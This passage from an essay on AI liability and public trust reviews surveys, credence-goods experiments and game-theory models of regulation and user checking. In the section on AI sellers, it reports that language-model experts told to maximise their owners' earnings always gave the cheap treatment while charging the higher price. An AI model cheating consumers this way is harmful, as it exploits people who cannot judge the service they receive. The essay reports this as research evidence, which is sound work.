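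AEI gives no figures for how much adoption these laws prevent, and Colorado's law had not taken effect when AEI wrote. AEI's principle that the same harm deserves the same remedy is close to that of the Commission, which wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as everyone else. AEI and the Commission disagree about whether general law already provides this. It may not if a victim of an algorithm has to pay experts thousands of euros to prove discrimination that would have been clear from a prejudiced manager's emails.

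The Commission agreed that heavy liability can deter companies. It decided against making defendants prove their innocence because this "may hamper innovation and reduce the uptake of AI-enabled products and services". In its consultation, most businesses that responded called strict liability disproportionate, while citizens and consumer organisations strongly supported it. Strict liability could therefore make customers more willing to use AI and companies less willing to offer it. If it persuaded a tenth more patients to accept an AI diagnosis but led a third of clinics to stop offering one, fewer people would use AI even though more trusted it.

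## Does liability raise trust in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured the public's trust in AI before and after a liability law took effect. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which are large but can't show whether liability raises trust. A few experiments are more useful because researchers changed who was liable and then watched what people chose. Game theorists have modelled how trust in AI might develop, but their models contain no data about real people.

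### What people say would make them trust AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is one of the largest surveys of trust in AI. The researchers surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

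Respondents then said whether particular safeguards would make them more willing to trust the system. Large majorities said almost all of them would, including knowing who is accountable (82%) and having a person able to intervene (84%). The results therefore seem to support safeguards in general more than liability or supervision in particular.

| "I would be more willing to trust the AI system if..." | Agreed |
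|---|---|
| people can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| somebody monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| organisations train their staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
| a person can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| laws or policies govern its use | 84% |
| it meets international standards | 83% |
| it is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
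| an independent third party vouches for it | 74% |

The respondents had little reason to reject any of the safeguards, because they didn't have to choose between them, pay for them or accept a slower service. The percentages also include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Someone who would never let an AI system diagnose them could truthfully say that clear accountability would make them a little more willing.

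The word "accountable" is also vague. Some respondents may have imagined a company paying compensation, and others a manager who has to explain the mistake or loses their job. So even a perfect survey on this question would be weak evidence about liability in particular.

The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. Since then, the share of people in those countries who said such safeguards would increase their trust had risen from 72% to 80%, while trust in AI had fallen in most of them. Perhaps people want more safeguards when they trust AI less, but that doesn't mean the safeguards would restore their trust.

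### The correlation between trust and regulation

People who considered the rules on AI adequate also tended to trust AI. The correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is high for a survey of attitudes. Statistically, differences in views of the rules can account for about 45% of the differences in trust.

However, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. About 43% considered the rules adequate, so at least a quarter of all respondents must have judged them adequate without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, only 5% knew of any, although the EU AI Act had been in force there for several months.

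Latvia and Finland are both subject to the EU's AI Act, but 52% of Latvians considered the rules and safeguards adequate, compared with 23% of Finns. National laws differ too, but people's answers seem more likely to reflect their general attitude to AI or to their government than their knowledge of the law.

If so, the correlation could arise in several ways without any law increasing anyone's trust:

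- People who like AI may assume that somebody is regulating it properly.
- People who trust institutions in general may trust both the lawmakers and the AI companies.
- Income may affect both answers. Among people with high incomes, 69% considered the rules sufficient, against 28% of those with low incomes, and the high earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI.

Part of the correlation may also come from the survey questions. The researchers used four questions to measure whether people considered the rules adequate, and one of them asked whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI. Someone who feels comfortable with AI in hospitals would probably also say they trust it, whatever they think of the safeguards.

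Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what drives trust in AI. The strongest factor was institutional, with a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for the expected benefits of AI, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about its risks. But the institutional factor combines the perceived adequacy of the rules with confidence that governments, companies and universities will use AI in the public interest. The researchers also had to assume that this confidence leads to trust in AI. People answered all the questions at about the same time, so the data might also fit a model in which trust in AI leads to the confidence instead.

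### Use without trust

People have adopted AI in enormous numbers since 2020, when the European Commission called trust a prerequisite for its uptake, but there is little sign that trust has grown. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly, while 54% were wary of trusting it. In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% in two years, while trust declined. By September 2026, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

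Distrust was rarely the reason people avoided AI at work. Among employees who never used it there, 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. Two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without evaluating it. People may distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer from it. If so, a law that raised general trust might not change their behaviour much.

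The evidence about organisations mostly concerns legal uncertainty. Many EU companies that were planning to use AI in 2020 named liability as an obstacle, and the World Health Organization's European office reported in 2025 that 86% of the countries it surveyed saw legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI in healthcare. Neither survey measured public trust.

### Buying something you can't judge

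A driver whose car makes a strange noise may not know whether it needs a new gearbox or just some oil. Even if a repair stops the noise, the driver can't tell whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Economists call services like this credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Medical treatment and much professional advice are also credence goods, so the term fits much of what people now ask AI systems to do.

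The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways. A mechanic might do too little and leave the car broken (undertreatment), do more than it needs (overtreatment), or charge for work that nobody did (overcharging). If drivers expect this, they may not go to a garage at all.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested which rules would bring buyers back to the market. In the experiment, 936 students played a market game for money over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had an equal chance of a big or a small problem and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. The seller posted a price for each treatment, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If the buyer declined, each player got 1.6 points.

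Suppose the seller charges 8 points for the expensive treatment. With no rules, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges 8 for it. The buyer gains 2 points if the problem is small and loses 8 if it is big, an average loss of 3, so the buyer should stay away. If the seller has to solve the problem, the buyer gains 2 points every time, which is more than the 1.6 from staying away.

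In the experiment, liability meant that the seller had to solve the buyer's problem. The experiment also tested verifiability, under which the buyer could see which treatment the seller provided and the seller could charge only for that one. An itemised car repair bill works similarly, since it lists the work but doesn't show whether the car needed it. The table shows the results when buyers met a randomly chosen seller each round and couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

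| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | Big problems that got the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | none possible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | none possible |

Verifiability barely changed the number of buyers, although standard economic theory predicts that it should work as well as liability. In theory, a seller can remove the temptation to cheat by setting prices that make both treatments equally profitable, and buyers should notice this. Only about 4% of the posted prices were set this way. If AI customers are similar, telling them what an AI system did would not reassure them much unless they could also tell whether it was the right thing to do.

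Buyers were right to be cautious when there was no liability. They earned an average of 1.00 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by never trading. Under liability they earned 2.12. Buyers without liability also learned from experience, trading 57% of the time after a seller had solved their problem in the previous round and 32% of the time after undertreatment.

Under liability, buyers could safely rely on the sellers to solve the problem, but not to charge the right price for it. The sellers still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 88% without any rule, a difference that was not statistically significant.

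The results were more worrying under competition. When buyers could choose among four sellers without liability or verifiability, prices fell and 73% of buyers traded. But sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers with big problems, and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. A government that measured trust by the number of customers would have thought this market was improving.

The results for liability are probably close to the best any liability law could achieve. A computer made undertreatment impossible, so no buyer had to hire an expert, prove a defect or find out that the seller had gone bankrupt. Under real liability law, some victims recover some of their losses months or years later. In Bohnet and colleagues' contract game, most sellers who dealt with strangers cheated when the chance of enforcement was 50%.

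### When the seller is an AI system

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used a version of the same game to study language models as experts. In some simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, played both the experts and the consumers. Without liability, none of the simulated consumers approached an expert, and with liability all of them did. This held even when Erlei instructed the AI experts to care about the consumers as well, because the consumers couldn't see the instructions. These results show how one language model plays the game and don't directly measure the public's trust.

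Real people's choices were less extreme. About 600 participants in the United States chose whether to approach AI experts that Erlei had instructed to earn as much as possible for their human owners. About 300 others chose among human experts. Each participant made the choice under all three rules. The table shows how many approached an expert.

| Rule | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
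| None | 66% | 44–50% |
| Liability | 78% | 77–78% |

The range for the AI experts covers three versions, which differed in whether Erlei had given the model data from earlier games. With no rule, people were clearly more reluctant to approach an AI expert than a human one. Under liability, the difference disappeared. This is the best evidence that liability can make people more willing to rely on AI, because real people made the choices, their payment depended on the outcome, and the experiment varied the rule.

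Their initial reluctance was well founded. With no rule, the AI experts always chose the cheap treatment and charged the higher price for it, whereas most human experts treated their customers honestly. If anything, participants weren't suspicious enough of the AI experts, since nearly half still approached one even though, at its prices, they would have done better on average by staying away.

Liability made it safer for consumers to approach an AI expert, but the owners kept most of the gains. Under liability, a group of four consumers earned 10.1 points in total from human experts, and the experts earned 5.2. With an AI expert that had no data from earlier games, consumers earned 7.6, slightly more than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying away, and the experts earned 12.4. These AI experts solved every problem, as they had to, but always charged the higher price. Another version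 of the AI charged less and left consumers with 13.7 points, so the outcome depended heavily on how the owner had set it up.

Erlei also tested disclosure as an alternative to liability. In another experiment with 610 consumers, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the total earnings of both sides. With no liability, 80% of consumers approached an expert when they could see the AI's goal, against 66% when they couldn't. If the AI always worked only for the expert, telling consumers this reduced the share who approached one from 70% to 56%. Disclosure therefore increased reliance on the better systems and reduced it on the worse ones, which is closer to calibrated trust than a general increase would be.

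This disclosure was more informative than verifiability because consumers learned what the AI was trying to achieve. It was also guaranteed to be true, whereas a real company could claim that its AI puts customers first without anyone being able to check. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be needed to make such claims credible. Liability for false statements would be one way to do this.

About 60% of the people who started the surveys dropped out or failed the comprehension questions, so the participants who remained probably understood the rules better than most people understand their legal rights. They also read the liability rule immediately before choosing, whereas most people in the Melbourne survey knew of no law on AI. A liability law that works as well as the one in the experiment could still have no effect on trust if nobody has heard of it.

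### Blame after a crash and the wish to buy

*The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution* (Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo, 2023), a study in China, tested how people react when somebody else decides who is liable. In the study, 1,524 people read about a fatal crash, based on the Uber crash in Tempe, that involved a distracted driver and an automated system that malfunctioned. They chose one of five ways to divide liability, from the driver bearing all of it to the manufacturer bearing all of it. The researchers then told each person that the local authority had chosen one of the five, which was picked at random.

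Respondents were less inclined to buy an automated vehicle if the authority put more of the liability for a crash on the driver than they themselves had. The analysis suggests that this was partly because they trusted the vehicles less, and partly because the decision made them feel worse and made the crash seem less acceptable. There was no significant effect if the authority put less liability on the driver than they had.

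Liability seems mainly to prevent a loss of trust here. Buyers were put off when they thought a driver had been treated too harshly, perhaps because they could imagine being that driver, but leniency didn't attract them. A manufacturer might therefore gain few buyers by accepting more liability than its customers thought fair. This casts doubt on the idea that companies can win trust by promising to pay for more than they have to, although a voluntary promise may not have the same effect as an authority's decision.

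The comparison isn't entirely random. No option was more generous to the driver than making the manufacturer bear all the liability, or harsher than making the driver bear it all, so people who wanted either extreme could never hear that the authority had gone further. The groups therefore differed in what they already believed as well as in the decision they heard. Paschalidis and colleagues also measured what people said they would buy, and a pedestrian deciding whether to accept such cars on the road might react very differently from a potential owner.

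### How few experiments test liability itself

Very few researchers have changed a liability rule and measured whether people's trust or reliance increased. Dulleck and colleagues did so for human sellers, Erlei for AI experts, and Paschalidis and colleagues for automated vehicles. Bohnet and colleagues varied contract enforcement, which is closely related to liability. Most experiments on responsibility for AI, such as the loan and drone studies, measure whom people blame, not whether they would use the system.

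Only the Chinese study included a human supervisor, the distracted driver, and it didn't test whether making someone liable for poor supervision increases trust in that supervision. The argument for liability most needs evidence for this claim. Researchers could test it fairly easily by offering patients an AI diagnosis that a doctor has checked, telling some of them that the hospital must pay if the doctor misses an error, and comparing how many in each group accept the diagnosis.

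The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon make a larger test possible, because some countries are writing it into national law later than others. Researchers could run the same survey in countries that adopt it early and countries that adopt it late, before and after the early ones do so, to see whether trust rises faster where the law is in force. They would also have to measure whether people knew about the law, because finding no difference could mean either that liability doesn't affect trust or that people hadn't noticed the law.

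### What the game models add

In evolutionary game theory models of trust in AI, users, developers and sometimes regulators each choose among a few strategies. The more profitable strategies gradually become more common as people copy whoever is doing better. These models can show whether a set of incentives is consistent with lasting trust, but their numbers are assumptions.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled all three groups. Users adopt AI or don't, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or save themselves the expense. Making AI safe costs the developer extra. Making it unsafe brings a punishment, but only if a user adopts the system and a regulator enforces the rules. A developer therefore does better by being safe when

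*punishment × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > extra cost of safety.*

In one example, the punishment for unsafe AI is 1.5, three times the 0.5 cost of safety. It deters developers only if the share of users who adopt AI, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce the rules, exceeds one-third. If 60% of users adopt AI and half of the regulators enforce the rules, the product is 0.3, so developers still do better by building unsafe AI.

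In the basic version of the model, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules. If unsafe AI harms users on balance, they stop using AI. If it is worse than safe AI but still useful, everybody adopts it, even though developers are not making it safe and regulators are not enforcing the rules. In this second case, trust is high by the usual measure, but trustworthiness is very low.

Alalawi and colleagues modeled two remedies. The first was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which could lead to a cycle. Once developers behave well, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing the rules, and unsafe AI returns. In the second, users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in the model are funded only when people use AI, so careless ones lose money. This produced lasting trust and safe AI if enforcement was cheap, but not if it cost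 more than the funding it brought in.

Real users would find it hard to play this role, because they would need to know which regulator is responsible for an AI system and how well that regulator does its job. Most people in the Melbourne survey couldn't name a single rule.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users and developers interact repeatedly, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users check every round and leave if the system turns out to be unsafe. Some check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, and only occasionally after that. Others adopt AI and never check.

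In the model, complete trust makes unsafe AI more profitable than safe AI. A developer earns 4 points per round from each user, minus 0.5 if its AI is safe or a punishment of 0.1 if it is unsafe. With a user who never checks, the developer therefore earns 3.9 points per round from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI. With a user who checks, unsafe AI earns 3.9 points in the first round and then nothing, an average of 0.39 over ten rounds. Users who check therefore give the developer a strong reason to make its AI safe, even though the punishment is tiny.

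If all users start by adopting AI, then with these numbers safe AI is more profitable for developers as long as more than about 11% of users check. The rest can rely on those checks. But each user would rather leave the checking to others, so the number of checkers tends to fall until unsafe AI becomes more profitable. In simulations with these numbers, developers ended up building safe AI when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, they alternated between safe and unsafe AI. At a cost of 1, they ended up building unsafe AI and users stopped using it.

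When the punishment for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe, developers do better by being safe even if nobody checks, and users can adopt AI without checking it. Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should combine meaningful penalties with cheap ways to check AI systems, such as accessible audits and independent evaluations. The punishment in their model could stand for either fines or liability, so the model can't show which works better.

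The model probably understates the danger of blind trust. It assumes the developer is punished whenever somebody uses an unsafe system, even if nobody notices the problem. In practice, a victim usually has to notice the harm before anyone is held liable, and most of the organisations in Anthropic's test incidents did not notice. If users stop checking because they expect the law to protect them, fewer of them will discover harm they could sue over, and the developer's expected punishment will fall.
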